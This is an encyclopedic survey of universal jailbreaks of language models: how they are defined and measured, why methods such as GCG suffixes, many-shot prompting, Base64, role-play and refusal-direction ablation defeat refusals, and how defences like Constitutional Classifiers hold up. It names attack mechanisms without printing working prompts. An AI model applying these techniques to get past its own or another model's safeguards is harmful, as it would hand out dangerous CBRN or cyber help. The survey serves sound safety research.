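# Universal jailbreaks of language models

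## What a universal jailbreak is and how it is measured

A universal jailbreak is a single, reusable way of prompting a language model that gets it to answer most or all harmful requests in some domain. An ordinary jailbreak may get past the model's safeguards for only one question. The domains that worry developers most are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Someone with a universal jailbreak for one of these domains can ask the model question after question, much as if its developer had never trained it to refuse.

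### Where refusals come from

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, including any information it contains about poisons or malware. Developers then use safety training to make the model decline certain requests. In its simplest form, the developer pairs forbidden requests with refusals and adjusts the model until it produces such refusals by itself. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with a harmless subject, grade-school maths. They used fewer than 9,000 training examples to teach Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose parameters are public, to refuse maths questions, and it then refused 95.5% of them. A further round of training on ordinary questions and answers undid the refusals and showed that the model's maths skill was largely intact.

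Safety training mostly changes a model's behavior and leaves its capabilities intact, so a jailbreak only has to get around the refusal.

A safeguard classifier is a second defence, separate from the model, that reads the exchange and blocks it if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built for CBRN topics. One reads what the user sends. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates at each word fragment how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level. Both learn from examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes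 for mustard gas.

An attacker now has to get past both the model's safety training and the classifiers with the same prompt. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red teaming (authorised attempts to break the system), a model with safety training alone gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers 14% of the time. With both classifiers added, the figure was 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave such answers to only 16% of these prompts, probably because the testers had distorted many of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

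### Across requests, across models

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a "(potentially automated) prompting approach" that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and yields highly detailed harmful information. Each part of the definition reflects what an attacker without expertise would need. The answers have to be reliable because the attacker cannot check the science. The jailbreak has to work on most queries because making a weapon takes many steps, and help with only one or two is of little use. The answers also have to be detailed because general textbook knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

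"Universal" describes how an attack fares across requests, while "transferable" usually means that an attack found on one model also works on others. An attack can easily have one property without the other. For example, GCG, an optimisation method from 2023, searches for a string of characters to paste after a request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) tested two versions of GCG on 313 forbidden requests and found that they were effective across requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not transfer to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because the makers of newer models had trained them to resist such strings. Conversely, a trick that extracts only one particular recipe from ten different models transfers well but is not universal on any of them.

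The idea behind a jailbreak may also transfer better than its exact text. Providers patch exact prompts once they circulate, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the mechanisms of published jailbreaks in new wording for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI.

### A prompt or a procedure?

A fixed suffix is easy to measure because the attacker pastes the same string after every request, and anyone can count how often it works. A reusable template is nearly as easy to measure. It is a block of text, often a role-play, with a gap for the request. One example is "Do Anything Now", a persona prompt that Sharma and colleagues describe as a universal jailbreak.

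A jailbreak that gets every question answered may not count as universal if the user has to redo much of the work for each question. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons, and four participants obtained detailed answers to all eight. The company judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had fed parts of the answer to the model to pass the last question and had substantially changed the prompt for some of the others. The remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria.

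Some attacks do all of the work again each time, by design:

- PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), sets one model to write prompts against another. A judge scores each reply, and after a failure the attacking model reads what happened and tries a new prompt.
- Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced, opens with a harmless question and escalates over a conversation, building on the model's own replies.
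- Best-of-N, from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sends random variations of the same request until one of them gets a harmful answer.

The Best-of-N results, now of historical interest, show that a method in this group can be general even though the prompts it finds are unreliable, including for the requests that produced them. With up to 10,000 variations per request, the method succeeded on 89% of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once in plain words worked 0.6% of the time. When the researchers resent the successful text prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average. Hughes and colleagues use the term "universal" only for prefixes that they optimised so that the same one would work on many requests.

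They also proposed a power law for how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, N: −log(success rate) = a·N^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, the formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported a later change in the curve's shape, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets.

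Definitions differ on whether such procedures count as universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's includes the words "potentially automated", so it covers them if they work across nearly the whole domain. Timm and colleagues exclude any method that searches against the live model for a prompt that works, which rules out PAIR. A fixed prompt can be reused after one search, but a per-request procedure takes money and attempts for every new question. It also needs a judge who can pick the one good answer out of thousands of failures. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and then reviewed the flagged answers by hand, which a novice asking about chemistry would struggle to do. It seems clearest to call these methods general, and to keep "universal jailbreak" for a prompt that someone can reuse without a new search.

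A collection of narrow jailbreaks can come close to the same result, though. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods, and on GPT-4o the best single one averaged 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best method for each request raised the average to 0.95.

### How many answers are enough

Even with a fixed prompt, measuring universality requires a threshold for "most". Sharma and colleagues report on a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, in which participants faced ten CBRN questions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to obtain detailed answers to all ten, which is stricter than the "vast majority" in the definition. No jailbreak met this requirement. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from an unguarded model, on a checklist of the harmful details such answers contain.

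Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, so a jailbreak must succeed on at least 55. In their description of the method, they instead give the threshold as "at least 75%", which would require 54. Two of the four leading models in their main comparison had universal jailbreaks.

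An attack that gets a model to answer eight out of ten questions, all in one domain, is universal by FAR.AI's rule but fails by the bug bounty's. A headline that one company's model "has universal jailbreaks" and another's "has none" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule applied.

Neither rule is clearly better. Requiring success on all ten questions reflects the idea that an attacker needs help at every step, but with so few questions, one unusually hard one can decide the result. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working on each question would pass all ten only about a third of the time. The 75% rule uses more requests and is less affected by a few unusual ones, but an attack can meet it while failing on a quarter of the domain, which may be the part that matters.

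The 75% rule is also stricter in practice than it looks, because the automatic judge misses successes. Compared with human labels, Timm and colleagues' scoring wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones, rising to 33% in biology. If that 33% rate were the same for every attack, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the threshold. This is a rough calculation, since strong attacks may well produce answers that are easier to recognise, but it is a reason to treat a count of zero in biology with some caution.

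### Answers that are worth nothing

A success rate is meaningful only if the replies counted as successes are useful to the attacker. Early studies often counted any reply that was not a refusal. Souly and colleagues examined a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They tried to reproduce the published example, which appeared to show bomb-making instructions, but the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They call such results empty jailbreaks.

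Their remedy, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each answer with the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. So does a willing answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for how convincing it is scores 0.5. Against 1,361 responses that people had labelled, the crude method of searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, on a scale that only goes up to 1. StrongREJECT was off by 0.01.

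Part of the gap arose because jailbreaks tend to make models worse at the task, which surprised the researchers. They tested their 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without them, and on GPT-4o using harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax and found a clean way to measure it. Grading a bomb recipe is hard, and grading arithmetic is easy. So they made models refuse harmless questions in maths and biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

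tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before

They measure the tax only on questions the model answered, so that an attack that often fails to get an answer does not appear to reduce accuracy. The tax ranged from almost nothing, for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, to 92% of maths accuracy, for PAIR. Attacks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes. The tax was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

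That last finding has not held up as a general rule. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five benchmarks, mostly biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Across the models, accuracy fell more on reasoning tasks than on recall. The loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly checks knowledge.

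The mix of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and a weak model loses accuracy largely because it cannot decode the question. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt, and if the rewrite garbles the question, a stronger target model cannot recover the missing information. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

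Their result has limits. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only Anthropic's models, using harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the company's current classifiers. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agentic task, even a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. Still, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% on the benchmarks under one automated attack that does get past the classifiers. Developers can no longer count on the jailbreak tax to degrade what an attacker obtains.

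### Why success rates do not compare

The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and found that this rate can't be readily compared across papers, because it depends on how success is judged. Translation into rarely used languages, the same family of attack that Souly and colleagues had doubted, scored 96.0% when any reply without refusal phrases counted as a success, the highest of the eight. Under a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions, it scored 2.7%, the lowest. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

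The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. The StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for 42%. Giving two of the attacks a similar number of tries and changing one's search method reversed their ranking. The study is small, with 50 requests, no repeated runs and a judge that nobody had validated for this setting, so its exact figures are less reliable than the size of the differences between them.

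The better-known results have the same problem. For versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by safety training, Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 78%, while Sharma and colleagues report 14% in one experiment and 86% in another. Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per request and counted incomplete answers as successes. The 14% figure comes from replayed prompts that seldom drew a detailed answer even from a model with no safety training. For the 86% figure, Sharma and colleagues first discarded every prompt that failed on such a model.

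## Why one attack can defeat refusals across many requests

Developers cannot write a separate refusal for every dangerous question, so they train a model on a limited number of examples. From these it learns a general tendency to refuse, which must also cover requests nobody anticipated. One prompt can work across many requests because the refusals all depend on this tendency. Researchers have looked for weaknesses in it at several levels, from the aims of training to the numbers inside the network.

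### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later work still starts from. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of abilities than the model learns from its training text, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

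To test this, they tried 30 prompting methods, including a control that just repeated the request, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The main set contained 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality, so their figures don't account for the jailbreak tax.

A simple case of competing objectives is an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeing phrase. Training discourages the model from refusing a harmless-looking instruction about style, and once the answer begins with that phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. On GPT-4, this instruction worked for 22% of the requests (seven), compared with 6% (two) when a plain greeting replaced the agreeing phrase. The difference is weak evidence by itself, but a second comparison supports the same conclusion.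 Rules against the usual wording of refusals worked for 25% of requests, while the reversed rules worked for none.

Role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now" exploit the same conflict with a dense set of instructions about how a character must behave. The most effective one that Wei and colleagues took from a public jailbreak site worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. Claude refused even a harmless question in a role-play prompt, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against role-play in particular. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method worked on Claude.

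A clear example of mismatched generalisation is Base64, a standard code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Requests written in Base64, with the answers also in Base64, worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. They worked only 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because it could not read them, so the more capable models had a weakness that it lacked. Role-play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so scale changed which attacks worked and did not simply add new weaknesses.

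The most effective attack combined several devices from both groups. It worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data, it worked 93% and 87% of the time, respectively. By most definitions this attack is a universal jailbreak, although its individual parts were only moderately effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination differs more from anything in its safety training.

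Rare languages should create the same kind of gap as ciphers, but only where the model can do the task in that language. The success rate of one translation attack fell sharply under a stricter judge, which shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's failure to understand a request for a failure to refuse it.

Models that accept images or sound have additional weaknesses. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the same two causes to these models, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds that developers often reuse components first trained separately on images or audio, which have their own known vulnerabilities. Attacks are also easier to search for in images than in text, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but must change text by at least a whole word fragment. There is less evidence on audio. Of the 65 works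 that the survey characterises in full, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

### The opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how the model chooses the first few tokens of a response, and calls this shallow safety alignment.

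Researchers put 330 harmful requests to versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that had no safety training. Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with a stock phrase of refusal, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. The models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them look safe just by teaching them to begin with one.

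Safety training seems to mainly affect the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of models with and without this training along the same harmful answers, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Forcing a trained model to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful completions from near zero to over 50%.

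The training process explains why the effect of safety training stops so early in an answer. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and if these nearly always open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations to penalise. Shallow alignment also helps explain why asking repeatedly can work, as in Best-of-N, since the model chooses its opening partly at random and an unusual opening may be enough to avoid a refusal.

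A newer experiment, reported in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), supports the causal claim. It compares a common training method with a staged version of it, measuring how strongly each lowers the probability of unsafe text at every position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average effect was 3.3 on the paper's scale for the common method and 9.0 for the staged version. The staged models also resisted forced openings better. Since the common method still had some effect deep into the answer, "shallow" is a matter of degree.

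*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal state partway through an answer, after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The state distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the longer the answer has run. So the model carries information about the harm well past the opening of its answer, even when that information does not stop it from writing.

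### How a suffix becomes universal

If the opening decides so much, an attacker does not need to search for a prompt that produces a full harmful answer. It is enough to find one that produces an agreeing first line. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, around this target. In simplified form, it looks for the suffix s that maximises

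Σ over models m, Σ over requests i, of log P_m(yᵢ | xᵢ + s)

Here xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is an opening that agrees to it and restates it, and P_m is the probability that model m gives to that opening. The method shortlists replacements for individual tokens using the model's gradients, which show roughly how a small change in the input would alter the result. It then tries a sample of these replacements and keeps the best.

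Summing over requests pushes the suffix towards universality, because a string that exploits a quirk of one question improves only that question's term. The logarithm also penalises complete failures heavily, since it falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. The search therefore favours strings that produce agreement whatever the request. Summing over models similarly encourages transfer, because it favours strings that exploit something the models share.

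Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and found that it worked almost as well on 100 others. On Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model, it succeeded on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 88% and 84%.

They then took suffixes from open-weight models and tried them on commercial models of the time, with 388 requests. These are historical figures, for models that their developers have long since replaced:

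| Model in 2023 | Request alone | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere the same paper reports success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These better-known high figures come from trying several suffixes on each request, so they overstate how often one reusable suffix would work. The PaLM 2 figures are also inflated, because the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies complied.

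The suffixes worked much less consistently across models than across requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made the two models unusually similar. Optimising a suffix for longer eventually made it transfer less well, which suggests that it was overfitting to the models used to optimise it. Souly and colleagues later reported that GCG failed to transfer to newer models, which fits this pattern.

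### Teaching by example inside the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used it to defeat refusals. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put the real question at the end. In their tests of malicious requests on Claude 2.0, five such exchanges had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

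The effect grew in a regular way. For n examples, they found

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets how high this value starts, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is the level it cannot fall below. With the invented values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives the harmful answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while 256 examples give it about 54%.

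Safety training raised the starting difficulty but did not lower α. In the invented case, doubling C to 20 means that an attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same 54%. The attack still works, but it needs a longer prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, suggests that this is because larger models tend to be better at learning from examples in general.

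Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, which is their main evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without harming the model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

The method is potentially universal because the examples do not have to match the topic of the final question. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests involving deception, but a varied set that left out deception worked as well as one that included it. An attacker with no harmful knowledge of a subject could therefore build a prompt for it from examples about other subjects.

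*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. Its meaning is less settled. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were updating the odds between two patterns, a safe assistant and a harmful one. Put simply,

odds after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r measures how much better the harmful pattern predicts each example. If the starting odds are one in a million and each example doubles them, 20 examples bring them to about even. Cutting the starting odds by another factor of a thousand adds only about ten more examples.

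Arora and colleagues saw roughly this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. Training had lowered the starting odds of unsafe answers, but with enough examples the model still followed the harmful pattern. They do not claim to have shown that models reason this way. Across seven models, their formula, the power law and two other curves had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) says that earlier studies had not explained why the examples make the model comply, and proposes that they act like a temporary round of fine-tuning.

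### One direction inside the network

As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers:

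r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They computed such differences at several layers and positions and kept the direction that controlled refusals best. In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the part of every activation that lay along this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

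The same edit worked across many kinds of requests, which is unusually direct evidence for a shared mechanism. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 requests, close to the 79.5% that GCG reached by searching for a new suffix for each request. The edit also reduced ability very little. The largest models scored within about 1.5 points of their original results on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

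After the edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. Evidently, something other than the erased direction could still produce refusals.

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study a suffix attack. On the small Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests activated the direction strongly, and adding random text made little difference. Adding a suffix that worked lowered the activation to about the level of harmless requests. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. They tested only one suffix on one model, and they do not present the result as a full explanation.

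Later work supports the practical finding more than the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction in much the same way from two newer small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked it by adding and removing it. But *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025, each able to control refusal.

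Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of questions that were merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed substantially, yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Adding a direction strongly enough to make a model refuse almost everything hides finer differences, so removing one is more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other groups. Refusal therefore has several parts, but safety refusals have enough in common that one change can defeat most of them.

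### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these accounts describe the same event at different levels. GCG targets the opening of the response, which works because alignment is shallow, and in at least one small model its suffix works by suppressing the refusal direction. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained readable words that roughly told the model to begin by agreeing, so the automatic search had independently produced a prompt that exploits the conflict between following instructions and refusing.

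Researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak hides the harm from the model or whether the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix weakened the refusal direction, and they note that earlier work had found the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found this separation in 2025, when jailbreaks suppressed a model's refusal but its internal signal of harm persisted. This finding fits competing objectives and shallow alignment well. It fits mismatched generalisation less well, because that explanation suggests an unfamiliar cipher would prevent the model from recognising the harm. An experiment on a plain-text suffix cannot settle what happens with a cipher.

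Wei and colleagues' two causes are also more useful for classifying attacks than for predicting how well they will work. We could not have predicted from "competing objectives" that the same role-play would work on three quarters of requests to one model and on none to another. The researchers could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, so they had only indirect evidence for either cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood, and tries to refine the two causes according to what each stage of training covered.

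Shallow alignment explains why changing the opening of a response is enough, but not which features of a prompt will change it. In-context learning explains little about attacks that contain no examples. The refusal direction best explains why one attack works across many requests to the same model. It does not by itself explain why attacks transfer between models, because researchers have to compute the direction separately for each model, and two models can both have one without responding to the same text. Similar training data may make models respond alike, as Zou and colleagues suggested for Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They proposed testing this by training comparable imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes from those imitations transfer better.

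## Defences and how well they have held

The first suffix attacks were easy to spot because the suffixes were gibberish. A filter can detect this by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, blocked prompts above a set perplexity and caught every GCG suffix they tried. Their filter also blocked some ordinary requests, and it would miss a role-play jailbreak in fluent English.

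*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits a different weakness of these suffixes: they usually stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy has an independent 70% chance of defeating the attack, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it 92% of the time. In the original tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on several models. But every request takes several runs of the model, and the method may not stop role-play jailbreaks, which still make sense with a few typos.

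### Retraining, filtering and patching

Other researchers changed the model itself. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, then trains it to refuse despite them. The developer doesn't have to think of a prompt that would cause those changes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that this method outperformed a strong earlier one with far less computation.

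Circuit breakers can stop harmful answers even when a model doesn't refuse. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to divert the internal states that normally lead to harmful text, so an answer breaks down even if the model has already agreed to help. Across a range of attacks on Mistral 7B, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

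Both methods did much worse against people than against automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had human testers attack the methods over multiple turns. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests, while the reported success rates for automated attacks were in the single digits.

Safeguard classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. An early one was Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter language model that sorts requests and answers into categories of harm. It matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public tests. Because it is also a language model, an attacker can try to mislead it too.

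A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to respond quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each new jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and retrained an input classifier on them. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. This defence can't help until someone notices the attack, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may have plenty of time to use it.

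In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually long public record of human testing. Claude writes their training examples from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden content. The developers then vary these examples, such as by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor to reduce mistaken blocks. When a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

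The best-known results come from two versions of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in a bug bounty, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. The 183 includes only people who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

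Anthropic built the second version to fix this, and tested it automatically on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The test included many of the most effective attacks of the time, but could not cover attacks invented later.

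In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo in which people tried to jailbreak its safeguards. The 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. The safeguards held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is closer to finding none in 3,000 than it seems. At a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, participants in a 3,000-hour trial would find none about 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed, but the 3,000-hour bug bounty alone was not strong evidence that the classifiers were unbreakable.

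The public demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses. But a real attacker would have more than a week.

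### A cheaper design

The original classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and further testing revealed attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This increased the computing needed for the safeguards by half. To reduce it, they added a first stage that uses less computing, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing, but the user can still get an answer.

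In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses activations the protected model has already computed:

P(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The probe and the classifier make somewhat different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either one alone.

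The team compared four designs by how many high-risk jailbreaks red-teamers found, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
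| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

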